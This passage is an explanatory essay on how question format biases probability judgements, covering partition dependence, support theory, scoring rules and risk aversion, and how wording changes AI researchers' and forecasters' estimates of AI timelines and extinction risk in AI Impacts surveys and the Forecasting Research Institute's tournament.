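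The participants were ordinary people, and Ding and Feldman compared wordings without checking forecasts against outcomes. Even so, the answers contain one error. The typical answer under the two-way wording was 23.75% for a single day, and giving each of the seven days that probability would make the week add up to 166% rather than 100%.

In 2005, Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested experts and reported that the pull towards giving each listed category an equal probability weakened as people knew more about the subject, but that specialists in decision analysis still showed it. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the disagreement between answers to different formats. The comparison doesn't establish which list of categories gave the better forecasts.

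The problem remains when experts can give a range instead of a single probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on how the possible outcomes are divided into categories, even though someone who knows nothing about an event could answer "between 0 and 100%" however many categories there are.

A correction is possible if the mixture model is right. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* sets out a model of this kind, proposes a simple method based on it for reducing partition dependence, and gives preliminary evidence that the method works. A short calculation shows why the model leaves room for one. Let λ again be 0.4, let the evidence support probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for outcomes A, B and C, and have the expert judge each event separately against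 its opposite, so that the equal share is always 50%:

- A gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.
- B gets 38%.
- "A or B" gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 44%.
- "A or C" gets 62%.

Every answer contains the same 20 points from the equal share, so subtracting one answer from another removes them. "A or B" minus B is 6 points, "A or B" minus A is 18, and "A or C" minus A is 36. Rescaling these differences to add up to 100% gives 10%, 30% and 60%, the probabilities that the evidence supports. The calculation works only if λ is the same for every judgement, and because it relies on differences between answers, small inconsistencies in the answers cause large errors.

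### Unpacking an event into its parts

In the accident example, splitting a category raises its total because each part claims its own equal share. It can also raise the total by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built *Support Theory* (1994) around this idea. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a level of support, s, that reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability that A rather than B is true is

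P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An event has at least as much support when its parts are named as when they aren't, and judging the parts separately gives a total support at least as high as naming them together. Suppose "equipment failure" has a support of 2 as the cause of a fire, and everything else has a support of 3. The probability of equipment failure is 2/5, or 40%. If the analyst instead lists wiring, motors and batteries, and each has a support of 1, the probability of equipment failure rises to 3/6, or 50%.

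Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death. On average, students put the probability of "natural causes" at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average probabilities added up to 73%.

Physicians' probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave physicians a description of a hospital patient and asked each one for the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average answers added up to 164%, so some of the probabilities were too high whatever happened to the patient.

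The two explanations call for different precautions. If unpacking corrects a failure of memory, the longer list may give the more accurate answer, and an analyst should name the parts of any event that experts might underestimate. If the extra probability comes from people giving each listed event an equal share, a longer list moves the bias to whichever event the analyst divided. Equal shares better explain the hottest-day result, because nobody needs reminding that a week has seven days. Later experiments found that unpacking can also lower a probability when the analyst lists unusual examples of an event, which contradicts the original version of support theory. An analyst can guard against both effects by asking some experts about the whole event and others about its parts, and treating the gap between their answers as a measure of uncertainty.

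### Probabilities below 1%

An error that hardly matters near 50% can change a small probability by a factor of ten or more. In the mixture model, a weight of 5% on an equal share of 50% turns a belief of 0.1% into a stated probability of 2.6%, but a belief of 40% into 40.5%.

The response scale may also lack the answer a person wants to give. On a slider that moves in whole percentage points, someone who believes 0.2% has to choose between zero and 1%, which is five times too high. On a line from 0 to 100%, one in a thousand and one in a million are separated by only about a tenth of one percent of the length. A logarithmic scale makes such differences easier to express by giving each factor of ten the same space. But a logarithmic scale from one in a million to certainty also has its midpoint at one in a thousand, instead of 50%. If uncertain people drift towards the middle, as Shubatt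 and Yang's participants did when they valued lotteries, the choice of scale will pull their answers towards very different numbers.

One reason to ask for probabilities as "1 in X" is that "1 in 50,000" is easier to state than "0.002%". The Forecasting Research Institute found that when people estimated the probability of human extinction, a "1 in X" format accompanied by examples of rare events produced answers orders of magnitude lower than percentages did. This comparison can't show which format was more accurate.

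In an older experiment, *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor asked members of the public how deadly various diseases and accidents were. Some estimated how many people die for every 100,000 affected, and others estimated how many survive for each one who dies. When converted to the same scale, the two sets of answers often differed by a factor of more than ten. The death rates were known, so Fischhoff and MacGregor could check accuracy, and neither format gave figures that an analyst could safely take literally.

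A comparison event helps people understand what a small number means, but it also influences how small a number they give. In the late 1970s, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from different causes. They told some people that electrocution killed about 1,000 and others that motor accidents killed about 50,000. Those told the smaller number gave lower estimates for other causes. Using several comparison events, spread over the whole range of plausible answers, would at least avoid favouring one part of it.

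Analysts can also distort the results when they combine answers. Suppose one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000. The average of the two probabilities is 0.505%, or about 1 in 198. The average of the two denominators is 5,050, and 1 in 5,050 is about 0.02%. The same two answers therefore give results that differ by a factor of about 25. The geometric mean gives 1 in 1,000 in both formats.

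Careless answers distort the mean more than the median. If 98% of respondents say 0.01% and 2% misread the question and say 50%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times what nearly everyone said, while the median is still 0.01%. Researchers comparing formats should therefore look at medians and check whether one format merely produces more mistakes than the other.

### Paying for accuracy brings risk preferences back

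Experimenters often pay people for accurate probabilities to encourage careful answers. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person who maximises the expected score does best by reporting their true probability. Under the quadratic scoring rule, with a maximum payment of $100, a person who reports probability q receives

$100 · (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens

$100 · (1 − q²) if it doesn't

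If the person's true belief is p, the expected payment simplifies to

$100 · (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²)

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. Someone who cares only about the average payment should therefore tell the truth.

But the reported probability is also a choice between gambles, so risk aversion affects it. For example, someone might believe an event has an 80% chance and have utility equal to the square root of the payment (the power curve with r = 0.5).

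| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | 9.04 |
| 74% | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | 9.07 |
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $83.00 | 9.06 |

Reporting 74% reduces the average payment by 36 cents but raises the lower payment by more than $9. This person's best report is just under 74%.

The general result comes from setting the derivative of expected utility to zero. Let W be the payment if the event happens, L the payment if it doesn't, and u′ the extra utility from one more dollar. At the best report,

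q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · u′(W)/u′(L)

For a report above 50%, W is larger than L. A risk-averse person gains less from an extra dollar when they already have more, so u′(W)/u′(L) is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the odds they believe. For a report below 50%, W is smaller than L, so the ratio is above 1 and the reported odds are higher than the odds they believe. Risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 50%, where the person receives $75 whatever happens.

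With the same square-root curve, a belief of 5% becomes a report of about 10.5%, a belief of 1% becomes 3.6%, and a belief of 0.1% becomes 0.8%. As the belief approaches zero, the absolute error shrinks but the relative error grows. An analyst who didn't know the person's attitude to risk would think their 0.1% belief was eight times as high as it was.

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, pointed out that probability weighting can also distort these reports, and proposed a way to correct for both. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended scoring rules to theories of choice other than expected utility. Their correction starts with events whose probabilities everyone knows. If someone reports 74% for an event with a known 80% chance, and also reports 74% for rain tomorrow, the analyst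 can infer that they believe the chance of rain is 80%. With reports on enough events of known probability, the analyst can draw a curve that converts any report from that person into a belief, without assuming anything about the shape of their utility.

The correction takes work because each person needs their own curve. It can also fail in the middle of the scale. Suppose someone is otherwise neutral to risk but weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains. They give any chance below about 64% a weight of less than a half, so their best report is exactly 50% for every belief between about 36% and 64%. No curve can recover which of those beliefs they hold. The method also assumes that people treat an uncertain event, such as rain, the same way as a known chance, but many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds.

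### Paying in lottery tickets

Another remedy tries to make risk attitudes irrelevant from the start. Sandroni and Shmaya explain the principle. There are only two possible payments, and the score determines the chance of getting the larger one. If the prize is $8 and the alternative is nothing, with u($0) = 0, expected utility is

(chance of winning) · u($8)

The person can't change u($8), so they should maximise the chance of winning whether or not they like risk. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, applies this with a rule that awards the prize when the person's error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. In their experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule.

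The remedy works in practice only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A computer selected a red or a blue urn. Students knew the probability of red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and only had to report it, so the experimenters could measure the error in any other answer.

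In the main version, students saw their chances of winning for each report they considered. When the chance of a red urn is 80%, truthfully reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the $8 prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead gives chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The instructions said plainly that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

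Students still reported something else 41.5% of the time, and missed by an average of 17 percentage points when they did. In a second version, about 60 other students received the same assurance but no details of the payment rule, and their error rate was 21.7%. The gap was widest when the known probability wasn't 50%:

| What students knew about the payment | Wrong reports | Wrong reports that moved towards 50% |
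|---|---|---|
| Full details | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No details | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Telling students exactly how the incentive worked made their answers worse. Confusion about the task can't explain this, because students who weren't told the details did the same task much better. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who gave false reports either. The calculator reduced the errors and removed the bias towards 50%, which suggests that some students couldn't combine the two chances of winning. Others seem to have wanted to hedge. One wrote that staying at 50–50 gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected.

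In another version, students learned about the payments gradually from feedback after each round. Their error rate rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds. Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and had students choose directly among the pairs of winning chances. Most students failed to pick the pair that gave them the best overall chance, so the errors come from how people perceive the incentives.

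Because the penalties are small, people lose little by hedging, especially near certainty. Someone who is 99% sure of red and reports 89% lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises their chance of winning if the urn is blue from 2% to 21%. The students never faced a probability as extreme as 99%, so the experiment doesn't show how many would hedge this way.

The bias can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants didn't see the details of the payment rule, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain why they entered more often, as in the original experiment. When participants did see the details, their stated beliefs bunched towards the centre, the gender difference in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped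 to explain the difference in entry.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. The reanalysis checks the calculations but adds no new participants. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a separate study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared incentive schemes of this kind with simply asking people what they thought. The more elaborate schemes did not always produce better data.

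An analyst's simplest response is to tell people that honest reports pay best and leave out the formula. In Pittsburgh the details were available on request at the end, and only one of the 60 students in that version asked for them. A panel of quantitatively trained experts might well ask, or work out the formula themselves. They might also realize that hedging doesn't help them, but Danz and colleagues tested students on known chances, so these results don't show which effect would be larger.

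## Surveys of AI researchers that vary the wording at random

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has randomly assigned different question wordings to the AI researchers it surveys. This measures how much the wording changes the answers, even though people forecasting the future of AI, unlike the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment, don't know the right probability.

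AI Impacts published the latest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though it dates from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, by 2098.

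AI Impacts invites people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year to its surveys. For the latest wave, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered them $50 and described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that interest in AI risk would not affect who took part.

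The surveys assign wordings to respondents at random, so a low response rate doesn't bias the comparison between wordings among the people who answered, but it does make it harder to tell what AI researchers in general believe. Portfolio adds that the latest wave probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

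### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate the probability that an event will have happened by a given year. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate the year by which the event will have a given probability of having happened. The 2023 survey randomly assigned each respondent to one format throughout, with equal probability.

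For HLMI, the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until 10%, 50% and 90%. Other timing questions, including the one about FAOL, used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any processing:

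| Event | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For HLMI, the fixed-years group put both a 10% and a 50% chance twice as far in the future as the other group did. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each person's answers and found the same ratio. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 years in the other. Fixed-years questions had also produced later dates in both earlier waves.

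The 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when the combined HLMI date moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The change between waves is still informative because both used the two formats in the same way. But a reader who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change in researchers' views.

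The gap between the two formats is too large to be due to chance. In the fixed-years group, the median forecast for retail sales jobs gave even odds of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of forecasts reached even odds before then. Nearly 400 people answered in each format, and with a sample of that size, chance can shift a median by about five percentile points, far less than the 35-point difference between the groups.

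AI Impacts also discarded some answers after assigning the formats, such as those with missing numbers and those in which the probability of an event fell as time passed. This could have made the two groups different. In 2023 it discarded about 1,360 of the 17,793 answers to all timing questions, or under 8%, which is too few to double a median.

The reason the formats disagree is less clear. In laboratory studies, stated probabilities drift towards the middle of the scale or towards equal shares, both of which are 50% for a yes-or-no event. Linear interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI gives about 23% after 10 years, 50% after 20 and 77% after 40, compared with fixed-years medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. A pull towards 50% could explain the lower fixed-years figure at 40 years, but it would have raised the 10-year figure instead of lowering it.

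Another possibility is that the wording of a fixed-probabilities question implies that the event will eventually become 90% likely. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" in a box meant for a number, whereas a fixed-years respondent can enter a low percentage. At most one answer in 200 to the 90% question for HLMI can have been "never", because AI Impacts recorded such answers as 100 million years and the mean answer was about 457,000 years. The format may have discouraged doubters from expressing their doubt, or there may have been hardly any doubters. Asking the fixed-probabilities group first whether the event will ever happen would help distinguish these explanations.

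### Every task or every occupation

Asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than full automation of labor (FAOL) changes the forecasts more than changing the question format does. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random subsets of respondents and combined the answers from both formats to get a single date for each question.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
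|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) also appears within each question format. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The fixed-years group gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL.

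Taken literally, the definitions can't explain the later date for FAOL. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, and could arrive earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. The definitions could explain a later date only if an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as coordinating them over months or taking responsibility for the result.

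However, respondents may not have taken the definitions literally. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier version of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe two misreadings that seemed possible from their trials of the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although both questions included an instruction to consider only what is feasible.

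The two questions also rest on different assumptions, but this can account for only a small part of the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human science continues "without major negative disruption". If that explained the whole gap, the probability of FAOL would be roughly the probability of HLMI multiplied by the chance that no disruption prevents it. The mean probabilities within 10 years were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, so the chance of disruption would have to be about 67%. Within 20 years the means were 34.7% and 12.3%, which implies about 65%. Few AI researchers can believe that science has a two-in-three chance of being seriously disrupted within a decade, and the risk should be higher over 20 years than over 10.

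Question order is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first. To be consistent, anyone who had just given 80 years for the occupation they named had to give at least 80 years for all occupations together.

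Question order would then have its effect through unpacking, because naming the jobs that machines still can't do makes full automation seem further away. Another forecast from 2023 suggests that people answering the HLMI question don't think of the hardest tasks. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics within 27 years, three years later than their date for machines doing every task better than people. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because machines could surpass mathematicians without having solved such a problem yet. The three-year gap is also much smaller than the 69-year gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts.

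Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and Portfolio reports the same of the latest wave. Random assignment shows that the definition, assumption and lead-in questions together move the date by decades, but not how much each contributes. To test the effect of the lead-in questions, AI Impacts could ask some respondents about FAOL without the questions on single occupations, and ask others about HLMI after they have named and dated the hardest task they can think of. If the gap nearly closed, the lead-in questions would be the main cause. If it stayed, people would have to mean different things by "tasks" and "occupations".

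### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question about human extinction. Each respondent got one of three versions, all beginning "What probability do you put on" and all asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions named different causes, and one set a time limit. These are the results from 2023:

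| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The three versions describe different events. Extinction at any time includes extinction within 100 years, so the third version should get lower answers than the first, and it did. The means differ by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 3.9), so that difference could be due to chance. The share of people who gave a probability of 10% or more differs by about 6 percentage points, slightly more than sampling error would easily produce.

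The event in the second version can't be more probable than the event in the first, because if humans lose control of AI systems and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. The first version also includes extinction through deliberate misuse. Yet the mean answer to the second version was 3.2 points higher, with a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. The second version also had the higher mean in the 2022 wave, 20.5% compared with 15.7%, although only about 150 people answered each version. Naming a specific way that extinction could happen seems to make it more believable, as unpacking would predict. A few respondents may also have read the second version as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI.

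The medians make this difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median near a popular answer can jump when a few people answer differently. In the first version, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. In the second, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

The same caution applies to the rise since 2023. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version, which has no time limit or named route, rose from 5% to 10% in the latest wave. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions together, the share giving 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Researchers appear to have become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median reflects a move of only about four in a hundred of them to answers of 10% or more.

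Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad category had the same median as the general extinction question, 5%, but a lower mean, 9% compared with 16.2%. The wording would lead one to expect a higher mean, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, which should raise the risk, and because "extremely bad" can include catastrophes other than extinction and disempowerment.

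Partition dependence predicts this direction, since an equal share is 20% for one of five categories and 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't. But it can't have affected everyone to the same degree. If every respondent had given even a 20% weight to an equal share of 50%, nobody would have answered below 10%, but more than half did. Probably a minority answer near 50% when they face a single question and have little idea of the answer. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check this by counting how many people gave 50% to the extinction question and far less to the matching category.

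AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, and that this holds across all four questions. The claim is sound for medians in this format, but anyone who needs an average for a calculation could take 9% or 19.4% from the same survey. All four questions asked for plain percentages, and none used the "1 in X" format with examples of rare events that produced far lower answers from the public. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that researchers would give similar answers in that format.

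Grace and colleagues think researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such large shifts. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This is weak reassurance, because people who already worry about a risk are likely to think about it more.

Comparisons between separate surveys are much harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an extra qualification, respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and the survey took place more than two years later. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes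 from the question.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points, from which Grace and colleagues calculated a single date for the whole group, 2047, in four steps.

1. Take one person's three points. Each consists of a number of years, t, and a probability, p.
2. Find the gamma curve that passes closest to them. The gamma distribution is a standard way to describe waiting times. It gives the probability that an event has happened within t years as

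   F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) · θ^k) · ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ) dx

   where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer chooses the k and θ that make the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three points as small as possible.
3. Do the same for every respondent. Then, for each future year, average everyone's probability that the event has happened by then.
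4. Find the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The method can work well. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, it gives probabilities of 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, which almost exactly match the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities group.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski found some large errors at the ends of the scale. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which makes the odds hundreds of times higher. The method allows this because it counts an error of ten percentage points near certainty as no worse than the same error around 50%. He recommends measuring errors in a way that penalises such changes in the odds, or using flexible curves that pass through all three points.

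The curve also gives dates that respondents never considered. Someone who gave the median fixed-years answers for FAOL would say 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits these answers closely and reaches 50% after about 158 years. If their 20-year answer were 1%, a curve with k = 3 would fit, and it reaches 50% after about 121 years. Changing one rounded answer by one percentage point therefore moves this person's date by nearly four decades. Such errors may partly cancel across hundreds of people, and Adamczewski found that flexible curves changed the combined results very little. But flexible curves also depend on assumptions beyond the last answer, so this check can't show that the late FAOL dates reflect what people would have said.

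The averaging step has a much larger effect. Suppose five people put the probability of an event by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. If their probabilities for 2150 are 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the mean is about 75% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher because it doesn't depend on how far the minority is from everyone else. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four single occupations.

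He also tried to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. The table compares his version with the original method, using the 2023 answers for both. His recalculated 50% date for FAOL, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
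| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In the new analysis, the headline date is 26 years later than in the HLMI result, although no respondent changed an answer. The period between a 20% and an 80% chance also shrinks from 79 years to 55, which makes researchers as a group look more certain.

Neither analysis is simply correct. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Averaging the years would be useless, since a single "never" among 1,000 answers, recorded as 100 million years, adds 100,000 years to the mean. He is moderately confident about combining HLMI and FAOL, but the survey left open whether respondents see them as one event. If they do, combining the answers removes a difference caused by wording, but otherwise 2073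 is not a date for either event.

He argues for combining them partly because he found evidence that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the FAOL date, so most readers would have learned only of the earlier date. His more modest recommendation is to show the spread of individual answers. In his combined analysis, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%, so no single date can represent both groups.

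### Scoring the formats against events

Random assignment shows that the format changes the answers, but not which format is closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. For HLMI in 2023, this combined estimates of 17 and 34 years into 24, which represents neither group. Equal weighting is reasonable given that uncertainty, but reporting 2040 and 2057 alongside 2047 would show readers how much the result depends on the weights. In a laboratory experiment, people were slightly more accurate when they were given a value and asked for the probability, which would favour the fixed-years dates. But that experiment used ordinary quantities with known answers, and such a small advantage is a poor guide to a gap this wide.

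The survey's narrower milestones allow a better test. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 of them, such as building a payment website from scratch or folding laundry as well as a shop employee. About 250 people forecast each milestone, split between the two formats. For 33 of the 39, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance of AI reaching the milestone within ten years. As judges decide which milestones AI systems have reached, they can score both groups' forecasts on the same events.

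The 39 scores will provide far less evidence than 39 independent tests, because progress on many of these milestones depends on the same advances. If AI develops faster than researchers expected, the format that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly every milestone, even if those dates are earlier than its respondents believed. Slow progress will likewise favor the format that produces later dates, whatever its respondents believed. It would be fairer to compare how well each format separates the early milestones from the late ones, since moving every forecast forward or back by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

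## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public for the probability of extinction, first as a percentage and later as a "1 in X" chance. The median answer fell by a factor of 750,000. FRI published the comparison in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), its report on a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters gave their own probabilities of extinction. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction only in percentages.

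### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

FRI surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimates as "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

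A few careless answers can't move a median that far. But FRI introduced the new format and the examples together, and people had already answered the first survey when they took the second, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. People may have learned from the examples what a very small probability looks like, or they may have copied a number from them, since 1 in 15 million is close to the figure for a newborn becoming president. The format may also have its own effect, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for rain and elections.

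Randomly assigning participants to four groups would separate these causes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the rare events first. A fifth group could see only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, before answering as "1 in X". If that group also gave tiny probabilities, the cause would be the format rather than the rarity of the examples.

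There is little reason to treat either median as the public's real belief. The lower one, 1 in 15 million, would make extinction from any cause this century less likely than a given newborn becoming president. It also looks too low next to the median superforecaster's estimate in FRI's tournament, which was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes. However, the superforecasters were also answering in percentages.

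The 5% figure also appears in *Public opinion about existential risk*, which describes an online survey of 395 people in the United States. Their median probabilities of extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The match shows that percentage questions give repeatable answers, but not that people believe the probability is 5%. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible may choose 5% because it is a convenient small number.

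### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks and related fields. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Later they worked in mixed teams and read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and FRI offered money for persuasive arguments.

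The table shows median probabilities by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the figures for an AI catastrophe come from *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. In the rows for a single cause, the experts specialize in that cause.

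| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if people seek confirmation of their existing views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. As support, they point out that people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

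That pattern is also consistent with honest belief. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction by AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so they expected almost all of the risk to come after 2030. Someone with that view has no reason to make unusual short-range forecasts. Practical problems may also explain some of the failure to persuade. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten nearly everything and had to rely on their own notes.

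### How much of the gap the format could explain

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in percentages. If that format inflates everyone's answers by the same factor, it raises both medians but doesn't change the ratio between them. The format can explain the gap between the two groups only if it affected the experts more.

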